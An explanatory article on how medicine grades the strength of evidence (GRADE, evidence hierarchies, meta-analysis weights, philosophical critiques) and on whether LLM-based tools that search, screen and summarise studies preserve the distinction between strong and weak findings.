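# Does AI evidence synthesis blur the difference between strong and weak findings?

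## How medicine separates strong findings from weak ones

Evidence synthesis means gathering the studies on a question and drawing an answer from them. Studies of a medical treatment often disagree, and some are far more trustworthy than others. A trial that randomly assigns several thousand patients to a drug or a placebo and keeps track of nearly all of them is better evidence than a comparison of forty patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Medical researchers have written rules for making these judgments, and findings in many reviews and guidelines now carry a label showing how well supported they are.

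More and more people get such findings through a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned patterns from a vast body of text and writes by predicting which words are likely to follow. Many chatbots that run on LLMs also search the web before they answer. Soares-Weiser, the chief executive of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, writes in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that tens of thousands of people now reach Cochrane's plain-language summaries through AI platforms, and that many never click through to the original. Those readers see the label only if the AI system includes it in its answer.

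### The steps of a systematic review

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the studies on a question, using a method the reviewers set in advance. If they chose the method after seeing the results, they could choose one that gave the answer they wanted. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a training document, lists ten steps, from defining the question to updating the published review.

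Reviewers usually frame the question in terms of a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, they might ask whether compression stockings, compared with no stockings, prevent blood clots in people on flights of more than six hours. They then search databases and trial registries for every study that might help, screen the records against the review's entry criteria and discard those that do not fit. From each remaining study they extract the numbers, including the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. Mistakes at this point can change how strong a study looks. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer who enters a standard error where the software expects a standard deviation. This makes the study's confidence interval too narrow,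 so its result looks more precise than it is.

Next the reviewers judge risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. For a randomised trial, they ask whether the order of assignment was truly random, whether the recruiting doctor could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and assessors knew who was getting which treatment, and how many patients were lost to follow-up. In the 2017 edition of its handbook, Cochrane distinguishes bias from imprecision by imagining the same study repeated many times. If the study is merely imprecise, the results scatter, while if it is biased, they are wrong on average. A larger sample reduces the scatter but not the bias.

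Reviewers then pool the results where pooling makes sense, rate the certainty for each outcome, and write a conclusion. Deeks and colleagues open their chapter on pooling with the heading "Do not start here!" because a combined estimate can mislead badly when the earlier steps have gone wrong.

### The evidence hierarchy

The quickest way to sort studies is by design, using an evidence hierarchy that ranks study types by how well they guard against error. The usual version puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top, followed by single randomised trials, cohort studies, case-control studies, case series and finally expert opinion.

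Medicine ranks study designs by the quality of their comparisons. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, including in ways nobody measured. A cohort study follows people who received a treatment and people who did not, but the two groups may have differed from the start. A case-control study starts with people who have and have not had the outcome, then looks back to see who received the treatment. Investigators can adjust statistically for the differences they know about, but some usually remain. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a guide to rating evidence in the medical journal *BMJ*, gives this residual confounding as the reason non-randomised studies as a class get a lower starting rating. A case series reports only on treated patients, so it has no comparison group.

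People who use this scheme accept that it has exceptions. One study followed more than 97,000 people after an outpatient colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. The study had no control group, but one would have added almost nothing, because bowels rarely bleed or perforate on their own in any given month. Guyatt and colleagues treat these figures as no more open to bias than those of a rigorous trial. Study design is therefore a sensible first guide to how strong a finding is, but it isn't enough to settle the question. Critics also raise broader objections to ranking evidence this way.

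### GRADE: a rating that starts from design

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for rating certainty of evidence, and is supported by more than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization. Certainty here means how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. Older texts use the term "quality", which GRADE's users have largely dropped, according to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*.

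Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence on four levels. At high certainty, they are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, they have limited confidence in the estimate, and at very low certainty they have hardly any.

The rating belongs to an outcome, and one treatment can have several. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, use the compression stockings as their example. For clots in the deep veins that cause no symptoms, nine studies with 2,637 participants showed a fall from about 10 per 1,000 travellers to 1 per 1,000, and the rating is high. For clots in the surface veins the risk fell from 13 to 6 per 1,000, but the confidence interval also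 allowed for a small increase, so the rating is moderate. Swelling of the legs went down by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is a lot. The rating is low all the same, because nobody had validated the scale and the measurement was not blind. The most striking effect in the table thus has the weakest support. When a guideline needs a single rating for the whole body of evidence, it usually takes the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

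Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in non-randomised studies, may start those studies at high, but they then normally lower the rating two levels, to low, for the lack of randomisation. Five concerns can lower the rating, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is very serious.

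The most familiar reason to downgrade evidence is risk of bias. Schünemann and colleagues contrast 22 trials of beta-blockers in heart failure, most of which were well run, with the evidence on surgery for a slipped disc. Only one of the surgery trials measured longer-term symptoms. Its treatment assignment was poorly concealed, and it relied on a crude rating by the surgeon, who knew which patients had had the operation. They downgrade that evidence by two levels because of these flaws.

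Reviewers lower the rating for inconsistency when studies give widely different results and nobody can explain why. If reviewers can explain the difference, they split the evidence instead. For example, surgery to clear the carotid artery helps patients with symptoms and severe narrowing but appears harmful in people with slight narrowing and no symptoms, so an average over both groups would be useless to either.

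Indirectness means that the studies address a related but different question from the one being asked. The trials may have enrolled mainly diabetics when the question concerns heart patients in general, measured a laboratory marker instead of something patients feel, or compared drugs A and B with placebo rather than with each other when doctors want to know which is better.

Imprecision means too few participants or events, and so a wide confidence interval. As a very rough guide, reviewers consider lowering the rating when the interval takes in a risk ratio below 0.75 or above 1.25. (A risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference.)

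The remaining concern is publication bias, which involves unpublished studies. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reader of the journals would therefore have seen 48 apparently positive trials. Reviewers can rarely obtain the missing trials, so they look for warning signs, such as a literature made up of small, industry-sponsored studies.

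Three things can raise a rating, almost always for non-randomised studies. The first is a large effect, because confounding alone seldom produces one. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 may raise the rating by one level, and a ratio above 5 or below 0.2 may raise it by two. Observational studies of bicycle helmets found an odds ratio for head injury of 0.31, which Schünemann and colleagues think is enough for moderate certainty. The second is a dose-response pattern. In observational studies, the painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of cardiovascular events by a third at doses below 25 mg a day and more than doubled it above that. The third is when every plausible bias works against the finding. A review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones, although the not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

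Core GRADE, a simplified 2025 version of GRADE, keeps only large effects and dose-response as reasons for rating evidence up, and Guyatt and colleagues warn that confounding can produce a dose-response pattern. Several case-control studies found that pancreatic cancer rose steadily with coffee drinking, but the cause was smoking, and people who smoked more also drank more coffee.

### The wording that carries the rating

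A certainty rating helps few readers if it appears only in a table. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends wording for each level of certainty. Writers say that a treatment "reduces" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably" or "likely" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they say that the evidence "is very uncertain". They describe the size of the effect separately, with terms such as "a large reduction", "slightly" or "little to no difference". A treatment with a large effect but low-certainty evidence "may result in a large reduction", and a careful writer would report the swelling result for the stockings this way.

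Draft sentences for reporting review findings were tested in workshops and on 110 people, mostly specialists in review methods. Of the 85 who answered the question, 84 agreed that a statement should convey both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. Respondents agreed much less on the wording. For low certainty, 52% found "likely" unacceptable, 50% rejected "appears" (some thought it sounded supernatural) and 57% rejected "suggests", which was included in the final list anyway. Some complained that "may" could be read as "may or may not". The vocabulary is therefore a convention, and a lay reader who has never seen the list might not realize that "probably" signals more certainty than "may".

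Even so, in this convention the verb phrase conveys the rating, so an editor who changes "may reduce" to "reduces" for style moves the finding up two levels. Human reviewers make this kind of mistake too. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 2,337 Cochrane reviews and found 139 cases in which the reviewers stressed a meaningful difference in a result that was not statistically significant. In about two thirds of these cases, they used a qualifying word. In 26.6%, they made an absolute claim that one treatment was better or more harmful, without mentioning the statistical uncertainty.

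### Four trials, four answers

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results, contains a judgment of strength of its own, in the form of weights. In the common inverse-variance method each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

weight = 1/SE²

pooled estimate = sum of (estimate × weight) / sum of weights

Halving a study's standard error quadruples its weight. For risk ratios, the analyst does the calculation with natural logarithms, so that halving and doubling the risk are equally far from no effect, then converts the result back to a ratio.

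In an invented example, four trials test the same drug. Three are small, and each has a log risk ratio of −0.50 with a standard error of 0.25. This is a risk ratio of 0.61, or a 39% cut in risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.99, so each result is just statistically significant. The fourth trial is large and has a log risk ratio of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.05. Its risk ratio is 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.10.

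Vote counting summarizes evidence by how many studies found a benefit, such as three trials out of four. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call counting by statistical significance "unacceptable". It ignores the size of the studies and their effects, and it treats a study too small to detect a benefit as one that found none. As the number of studies grows, the chance that the count will detect a real effect tends towards zero, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. McKenzie and Brennan also observe that people count votes without noticing whenever they write "most studies found".

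Pooling gives each small trial a weight of 1/0.25² = 16 and the large one a weight of 1/0.05² = 400, for a total of 448. The large trial's estimate is zero, so it adds nothing to the numerator, and the pooled log risk ratio is 3 × 16 × (−0.50) / 448 = −24/448 = −0.054. This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.95. The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1/√448 = 0.047, which gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.04, so the drug does little or nothing.

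This is a fixed-effect analysis. It treats all four trials as measurements of one and the same effect. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, and estimates the average. To do so it first needs the variance of the true effects, known as τ². In the simplest method, by DerSimonian and Laird, one adds up the weighted squared distances of the trials from the fixed-effect estimate. Here the total is 10.7, where chance alone would give about 3 (the number of trials minus one). Dividing the excess of 7.7 by a scaling factor that depends only on the weights, 89.1 in this case, gives τ² = 0.087. The analyst adds this amount to every trial's own variance before inverting it:

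| | Own variance | Fixed-effect weight | Share | Variance with τ² | Random-effects weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each small trial | 0.0625 | 16 | 3.6% | 0.149 | 6.7 | 21.4% |
| Large trial | 0.0025 | 400 | 89.3% | 0.089 | 11.2 | 35.8% |

The large trial's weight falls from 25 times that of a small trial to less than twice. The pooled risk ratio drops to 0.73, with an interval of 0.51 to 1.03, so the drug looks promising but narrowly misses significance. The method of estimating τ² hardly matters here, since restricted maximum likelihood, the current default in Cochrane's software, gives 0.74 (0.54 to 1.01).

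Both calculations are correct. If there is one true effect, the large trial measures it far better than the others do. If there are many, the large trial measures one of them very well but provides little information about the rest. Deeks and colleagues explain that small studies get extra weight because they are more useful for learning how effects vary than for estimating a single common effect. The same researchers warn that when small trials differ from large ones because of bias, a random-effects analysis makes the effect of that bias worse.

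The formulas can't show which number a reader should believe, because their only measure of a study's trustworthiness is its standard error. The three small trials may be the only ones published out of a dozen, which would explain why all of them only just reached significance. Their patients may instead have been sicker, or taken the drug more consistently, so that the benefit was real for them. Or the large study may be the flawed one. A badly confounded comparison drawn from a hospital database can also have a standard error of 0.05, and if the large study was like that, the best estimate is the one from the small trials alone, 0.61 (interval 0.46 to 0.80).

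Reviewers may judge the small trials to be at high risk of bias and the large one at low risk. Under a rule from Guyatt and colleagues, if the high-risk studies dominate the pooled estimate, reviewers pool all the studies and lower the certainty rating. If the low-risk studies contribute an appreciable share and give a clearly different answer, reviewers use only those studies and do not lower the rating for risk of bias. A review of corticosteroids for pneumonia therefore reported hospital stays one day shorter, based on three low-risk trials with 1,288 patients. Six high-risk trials with 359 patients had suggested a reduction of 4.4 days.

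In the invented example, the small trials carry 11% of the weight under fixed effects, so under the rule a team would use the large trial alone and report a risk ratio of 1.00. Under random effects, the small trials carry 64%, which falls between the two possible thresholds Guyatt and colleagues offer for "dominate", above 65% or at least 55%. A team using the higher threshold would report no effect, possibly with high certainty, while one using the lower threshold would report a risk ratio of 0.73 with reduced certainty. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists both the choice between fixed and random effects and the threshold for dominance among the things a human reviewer must still specify if an AI system is to help rate certainty.

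### Flattening

Even after medicine has graded its findings, a summary can flatten them without getting any fact wrong. Flattening makes findings with different support seem equally strong. "Compression stockings reduce deep-vein clots, surface-vein clots and swelling" states three findings with equal confidence, though their ratings are high, moderate and low. Confident wording like this leads people to act on weak evidence. Changing "reduce" to "may reduce" sounds more responsible, but it still doesn't show readers which claim to rely on. It also understates the well-supported one, which can lead people to pass over a treatment that works.

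Blurring strong and weak findings is different from factual error and from general overconfidence. A summary that said stockings increase the risk of clots would be wrong however well it graded its confidence. A writer who states every finding a little too confidently misleads the reader about how much anyone knows, but may still rank the findings correctly by strength.

This suggests a way to measure flattening: the rank correlation between the certainty a text conveys and the certainty experts assigned. Take a set of findings with GRADE ratings. Have readers who do not know the ratings score how certain each statement in the text sounds, then compare the two orderings. Spearman's coefficient, a common choice, is 1 when the orders match, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With four findings, one at each level, it works out like this:

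| Rated high | Rated moderate | Rated low | Rated very low | Rank correlation | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reduces | probably reduces | may reduce | very uncertain | 1.00 | none |
| reduces | reduces | probably reduces | may reduce | 0.95 | overconfidence |
| reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces | undefined | flattening, bold |
| may reduce | may reduce | may reduce | may reduce | undefined | flattening, hedged |
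| increases | probably increases | may increase | very uncertain | 1.00 | factual error (wrong direction) |

The coefficient is barely affected by overconfidence and not at all by factual errors, which is appropriate for a measure of flattening alone. A text can therefore score well and still be inaccurate, so a full test would have to check the facts and the overall level of confidence separately. The coefficient is undefined when every statement sounds equally certain, because there is no order to compare. An evaluator has to decide beforehand to count such a text as zero, since dropping it would remove the worst cases from the average.

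The set of findings also needs a spread of ratings, because if nearly all of them are rated low, there is little to tell apart. Experts applying GRADE do not always agree, so even a perfect summary would score somewhat below 1. A low score for an AI system means little without the score of a human-written summary of the same findings, because some Cochrane reviewers also state uncertain results as settled.

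## Disputes about ranking evidence by study design

Using experts' GRADE ratings to test whether AI synthesis blurs the difference between strong and weak findings assumes that the ratings are sound. The ratings start from study design, which several philosophers of science think is the wrong place to start. If they are right, an AI system that ignores the ranking by study design may judge evidence just as well, or even better.

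### What randomisation guarantees

In 2002 the philosopher John Worrall attacked the claim, often made by supporters of randomised trials, that random assignment guarantees groups that are alike in everything except the treatment. He argued that patients differ in indefinitely many ways that might affect the outcome. Random assignment may be unlikely to leave any particular factor unbalanced, but the chance of some imbalance, he said, "might for all anyone knows be high" (quoted and disputed by Senn, 2012, in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*). If each factor had an independent 5% chance of serious imbalance, a trial with 14 such factors would have a 51% chance of at least one serious imbalance, and a trial with 100 would almost certainly have one. Investigators can balance the factors they know about without randomising, so Worrall saw no reason to rank a carefully controlled non-randomised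 study below a trial.

The arithmetic is right, but a trial doesn't need every factor to balance. Statisticians such as Senn care about the net effect of all the imbalances on the outcome, which doesn't grow with the number of factors. Suppose patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points, whether that variation has ten causes or ten thousand. With 1,000 patients in each group, the chance difference between the groups has a standard error of 10 × √(2/1000) = 0.45 points. The combined imbalances therefore shift the result by less than 0.9 points in 95% of randomisations, and the confidence interval already allows for this. Nobody can do the same calculation when doctors choose who gets the drug. If they favour healthier patients, the groups might differ by 5 points at the outset, and enlarging the study to a million people wouldn't reduce that difference.

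Senn (2013) agrees with much else in Worrall's paper, and "guarantee" is indeed too strong a word. Randomisation also does not prevent bias that enters later, for instance when patients drop out. But Larroulet Philippi, in *There Is Cause to Randomize*, argues that the philosophers' objections do not show that randomising is pointless, and the blood pressure example suggests the same.

### Carrying a result to new patients

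*Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (Cartwright, 2007) explains a limit of even a perfect trial. In theory, the participants could be divided into subgroups whose members share all the other causes of recovery. If treated people in one of these subgroups recover more often than untreated people, only the treatment can explain the difference. Nobody can identify the subgroups, but an ideal trial spreads each of them evenly across its two arms. So if more people recover in the treated arm overall, the treatment must cause recovery in at least one subgroup, though not necessarily in all of them.

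The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover the other subgroups or people outside the trial. In an invented example, 70% of participants have a trait that makes the drug raise their chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. For the other 30%, the drug lowers that chance by 20 points. The average gain in the trial is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 points. In a clinic where the proportions are reversed, the same drug lowers the average chance of recovery by 8 points.

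A doctor who relies on the trial must therefore assume that the clinic's patients respond to the same causes as the trial's participants and come in the same mix. The trial provides no evidence for either assumption, and the doctor's conclusion can be no more certain than the weaker one. Cartwright sees a double standard in how advocates of trials treat human judgment. They reject matched observational studies because people can misjudge which differences matter, yet they need such judgments to apply a trial's results to anyone outside it.

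This is a good argument against treating a trial's rank as a measure of its relevance, but it doesn't favour observational studies in general, because they also describe particular people, as Cartwright acknowledges. GRADE assesses relevance separately, under indirectness.

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) lists four obstacles to using knowledge of how a treatment works to extrapolate its effects to a new population. Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, it may not hold outside the laboratory, and mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. Fourth, researchers may have to study the new population to learn whether the mechanism works the same way there, and then they no longer need to extrapolate. Howick and colleagues think such knowledge can still help where researchers have dealt with these problems.

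### Kinds of study and actual studies

Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, argues that a ranking of methods doesn't justify a ranking of the studies people use. An ideal trial may give stronger evidence than an ideal cohort study, but a reader has to choose between a particular trial and a particular cohort study, and either may be badly done. Appraisers of 107 trials of a single intervention could not tell, for 85% of the trials, whether the investigators had concealed the treatment assignment. Yet one textbook advised doctors to stop reading any study that wasn't randomised.

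His main example is RECORD, a trial that GlaxoSmithKline ran to show that its diabetes drug rosiglitazone was safe for the heart. The investigators counted hospital admissions and deaths from any cardiovascular cause. These very likely included many events unrelated to the drug, which made any difference between the groups harder to see. The investigators also enrolled unusually healthy people, who had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside the trial.

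The best design also depends on the question. Investigators usually choose participants, outcomes and analyses that help a trial detect benefit but reduce its power to detect harm. According to Stegenga, most serious harms are discovered through observational reports after a drug is on the market.

GRADE can address much of this criticism, because it lets reviewers rate evidence up or down, so a strong observational finding can rank above a poor trial. The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who Stegenga thinks has given the most sustained defence of hierarchies, would weigh together all evidence of sufficiently high quality. Stegenga replies that this keeps the hierarchy only in name, since study design no longer determines the ranking. He also thinks GRADE still gives too much influence to the initial rating based on study design. He thinks it would be more informative to score all the relevant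 features of a study at once, with weights that the appraisers can defend.

An experiment he had described two years earlier makes that alternative look less attractive. Jüni and colleagues pooled the same 17 trials 25 times, weighting them by a different quality scale each time, and the pooled effects differed by up to 117%. Detailed scores can be as arbitrary as a crude starting level. The objection is decisive against ranking studies by design alone, but against GRADE it only disputes how much weight design should get.

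### Reviews as a lens

Stegenga (2011) describes the Jüni experiment in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?*, which argues against ranking meta-analysis at the top of the evidence hierarchy. He argues that a method should rank first only if it leads different people with the same evidence to similar answers. But meta-analysts have to choose which studies to include, how to measure the effect, how to score quality and how to average, and their choices can change the result.

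One of his examples uses two tiny trials. The outcome occurs in 50% of the treated group and 25% of the controls in the first trial, and in 75% and 37.5% in the second. The trials agree when compared by risk ratio, which is 2 in both, but disagree when compared by risk difference, which is 25 percentage points in the first and 37.5 in the second.

Published meta-analyses also reach conflicting conclusions. Two in the same issue of the *BMJ* examined a common class of antidepressants, and one found no association with suicide attempts while the other found a fairly strong one. Of 106 reviews of passive smoking, 39 concluded that it was harmless, and reviewers with tobacco industry funding were 88 times more likely than others to reach that conclusion.

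*In defense of meta-analysis* (2019) replies that most such criticisms overlook the full range of methods available to analysts, and that the rest also apply to other ways of combining evidence. The second point weakens Stegenga's preferred alternative, weighing many kinds of evidence using a list of considerations from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill. Stegenga concedes that this approach has no formal method and that people could apply it differently. A protocol written in advance at least makes some of the choices visible.

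A sympathetic review of Stegenga's later book *Medical Nihilism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, disputes that meta-analyses are at the top of the hierarchy. Murad and colleagues removed systematic reviews from the top when they redrew the evidence pyramid in 2016, and treated a review as a lens for viewing the studies beneath it. They also made the lines between study designs wavy, to show that a well-run cohort study can be more trustworthy than a poor trial. On this view, a review can reveal how good the evidence is but cannot make it better, so a review of five biased trials does not outrank one sound trial. Blunt argues in *The Pyramid Schema* that the turn to pyramids was a step backwards for evidence-based medicine.

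### Evidence about mechanisms

Hierarchies put knowledge of how a treatment works near the bottom or leave it out. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause requires both evidence that the treatment makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism linking them. Without a plausible mechanism, they said, a correlation is probably spurious. Storks, for example, may be more common where birth rates are high, but they don't cause births. Russo and Williamson also noted that doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented childbed fever, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it.

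Howick's *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011) draws the opposite lesson from the same story, because mothers and babies died while doctors waited for an explanation. People took aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because the reasoning seemed sound, until trials found that the drugs were useless or harmful. By one estimate he cites, the drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

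He does accept mechanistic reasoning when the chain has no obvious gaps and allows for the body's complexity. For example, a large goitre can obstruct the airway, and good evidence shows that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Radiotherapy should therefore help patients with large goitres breathe, and researchers who tested this in a trial found that it did.

Part of the disagreement is about what Russo and Williamson meant. Williamson told Howick that he asks only for evidence that some suitable mechanism exists, and that a trial could provide it. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds several ambiguities in the thesis and concludes that it is true on some readings and false on others. If a trial can supply both kinds of evidence, the thesis gives little reason to rank trials lower. The goitre case is a bigger problem for a strict hierarchy, since the reasoning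 was strong before any trial had measured breathing.

### Smoking and hormone replacement

In the 1950s Richard Doll and Bradford Hill found a correlation between smoking and lung cancer in studies without randomisation. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a genetic predisposition might cause both, and that only a controlled experiment could settle the question. Such an experiment would have been unethical. Hill instead listed features that together made a causal link convincing, including the strength of the association, its consistency across studies and a rise in risk with dose, and he was right that smoking causes lung cancer. GRADE's upgrades for large effects and dose-response reflect the same reasoning.

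A large randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy conflicted with earlier observational studies. In 1987 Petitti and colleagues compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, following them for ten years or more, and found lower mortality among the users from every cause except cancer. Other observational studies agreed, and biologists could describe a mechanism involving blood fats, blood vessels and clotting. Doctors prescribed the hormones widely, but in 2002 the randomised trial suggested that they increased the risk of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer.

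Howick admits that it would be circular to believe the trial just because it was a trial. But there was a separate reason to doubt the earlier data, in which women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones are very unlikely to prevent homicide, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers argue that hormones protect the heart in women aged 50 to 59, and that the trial missed this because many of its participants were over 60. Even if they are right, the trial is still evidence against giving hormones to older women to protect the heart.

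In both of these famous cases, anyone who examined more than a study's design could have found the reasons for trusting or doubting it. Two cases are too few to show how often a hierarchy of evidence misleads.

### How far trained raters agree

In 2013 Mustafa and colleagues reported a test in which students of research methods and members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes after training. When they relied on a general impression, the reliability between two raters was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the GRADE members, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they used GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72. GRADE makes judgments much more consistent, but raters can still reasonably disagree.

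Reviewers can agree even less on the judgments that feed into a GRADE rating. Stegenga describes a study in which five trained reviewers assessed 163 trial manuscripts with Cochrane's risk of bias tool. Their agreement was very low, even though they were assessing only one type of study. A single expert's rating is therefore a poor standard for judging an AI system, and a one-level difference between the two on one outcome means little.

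### Telling a loss from a correction

If design alone doesn't determine the strength of a finding, a synthesis has to preserve the reasons for trusting each finding as well as its rank. *Assessing the quality of research* suggests accompanying important recommendations with a brief description of the central evidence, such as double-blind randomised trials with a high degree of follow-up over three years, and an explanation of why those qualities matter. Readers who disagree with the rating can then see where.

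The reasons also show whether a departure from the hierarchy is a mistake. An AI summary that gives observational reports of heart problems with rosiglitazone more weight than the RECORD trial may be right to do so, because the trial's broad outcome and healthy participants could have hidden a real harm. A summary that relies on the 1987 cohort study over the 2002 trial to tell a woman of 65 that hormones will protect her heart is wrong, because the cohort study has the more serious known flaw. Both summaries place a lower-ranked design above a trial, so judging them only by whether they follow the hierarchy would penalise them equally.

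An evaluator can tell such cases apart by asking for a reason tied to the particular studies, checking it against the study reports, and asking whether it would count equally if the results had pointed the other way. With an AI system, the evaluator can test this directly. Reversing the direction of a study's result, while leaving its methods and the size of the effect alone, should not change the system's judgment of its risk of bias. Adding a serious flaw to the methods should make the judgment less favourable.

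## Searching for and screening studies

An AI system can weigh only the studies it has found. If its search misses the one large trial on a question, it will rate and describe an incomplete body of evidence, however careful it is.

### From a question to a shortlist

Human reviewers usually search with long lists of terms joined by AND and OR, and the database returns every record that matches. LLM-based systems more often rank articles. Suppose someone asks whether staying on antidepressants after recovering from major depression prevents a relapse. The LLM turns the question into one or more queries, and a program called a retriever scores every article in its collection against them. Older retrievers count shared words and give rare words more weight. Newer ones convert the query and each abstract into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and score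 how closely the lists match. An LLM then screens the titles and abstracts of the top 20 or 200 articles against the entry criteria. More careful systems also screen the full texts of the articles that pass. The simplest systems skip screening and write an answer directly from the ranked list.

The retriever's score measures how well an article's wording matches the query. A trial with 4,000 patients and one with 40 can get nearly identical scores if their abstracts differ in little but the numbers. Adding "randomised trial" to the query helps only a little, because the same words appear in protocols for trials that have not started and in reviews of trials.

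*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 422 expert meta-analyses published in Nature family journals and a collection of 140,585 articles. The best retriever gave top-20 rankings to 1,135 articles that the expert reviewers had not included. Of these, 167 were other reviews and 38 were protocols or similar publications. Most of the rest were on the right topic, and someone had to check their population, comparison, outcome or study design to decide whether they qualified. One of the two hardest questions concerned salt intake and called for observational studies, genetic studies and randomised trials together. The retriever put fewer than 30% of the right articles in its top 100, partly because titles and abstracts often say little about study design.

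In a systematic review, ranking studies without regard to the strength of their evidence does little harm, because the reviewers judge strength later. Human screeners mostly ignore strength too, except where the inclusion criteria specify a study design. A system that goes straight from ranking to answer has no later assessment of strength, so its developers have to include study design or level of evidence in the ranking.

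### Finding the studies

Early chatbots were bad at searching for relevant studies. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared AI tools with human reviewers. Three of them tested searching, and the tools missed between 68% and 96% of the relevant studies, with a median of 91%. In one of the three, the AI tools took between 5 and 57 minutes to design a search, while the humans took 644 minutes. The tools date from 2023 and 2024, and Clark and colleagues found most of the 19 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias. Many used a single review or were run by researchers who already knew the right answers.

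A newer model did much better. In *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the GPT-5 Pro series wrote search strings that captured 85% of the studies in five reviews, which is within the range reported for humans. All five reviews came from the researchers' own group, so the result may not hold for other topics.

Even a good query can't find studies in a database that the system can't access. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, warns in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that AI tools give a false sense of having searched everything. Many of these tools rely on papers that are free to read. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an automated meta-analysis system that missed two studies from an expert meta-analysis, one of them because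 it could not readily get the full text.

### Screening the records

Screening tests are easy to misread because nearly all the records are irrelevant. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) reanalysed a test with 4,496 records, 172 of them eligible. One model rejected every record, which made it 96.17% accurate even though it found none of the eligible studies. Its sensitivity, the share of eligible studies kept, was zero. But a model that keeps every record has perfect sensitivity, so readers also need to know how many irrelevant records a model kept.

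Madeyski and colleagues recommend a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely screening decisions match the right answers (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The weighted version treats losing an eligible study as ten times worse than keeping an irrelevant one. In a software engineering study with 9,695 articles, the model with the best accuracy lost 63.3% of the eligible studies, while the model with the best weighted coefficient lost 5.8%.

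Reported sensitivity, the share of relevant records that a tool keeps, varies widely. In the studies that Clark and colleagues reviewed, AI tools wrongly excluded between 1% and 83% of relevant records, with a median of 28%. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* covers 23 Cochrane reviews and 119,695 records. The best combinations of model and prompt kept 75.6% to 100% of the eligible studies, but only 0.4% to 9.6% of the records they kept were eligible. On a smaller set, the most sensitive human kept 77.5% of the eligible studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* found a similar range of sensitivity, 77% to 100%, for three models on five reviews.

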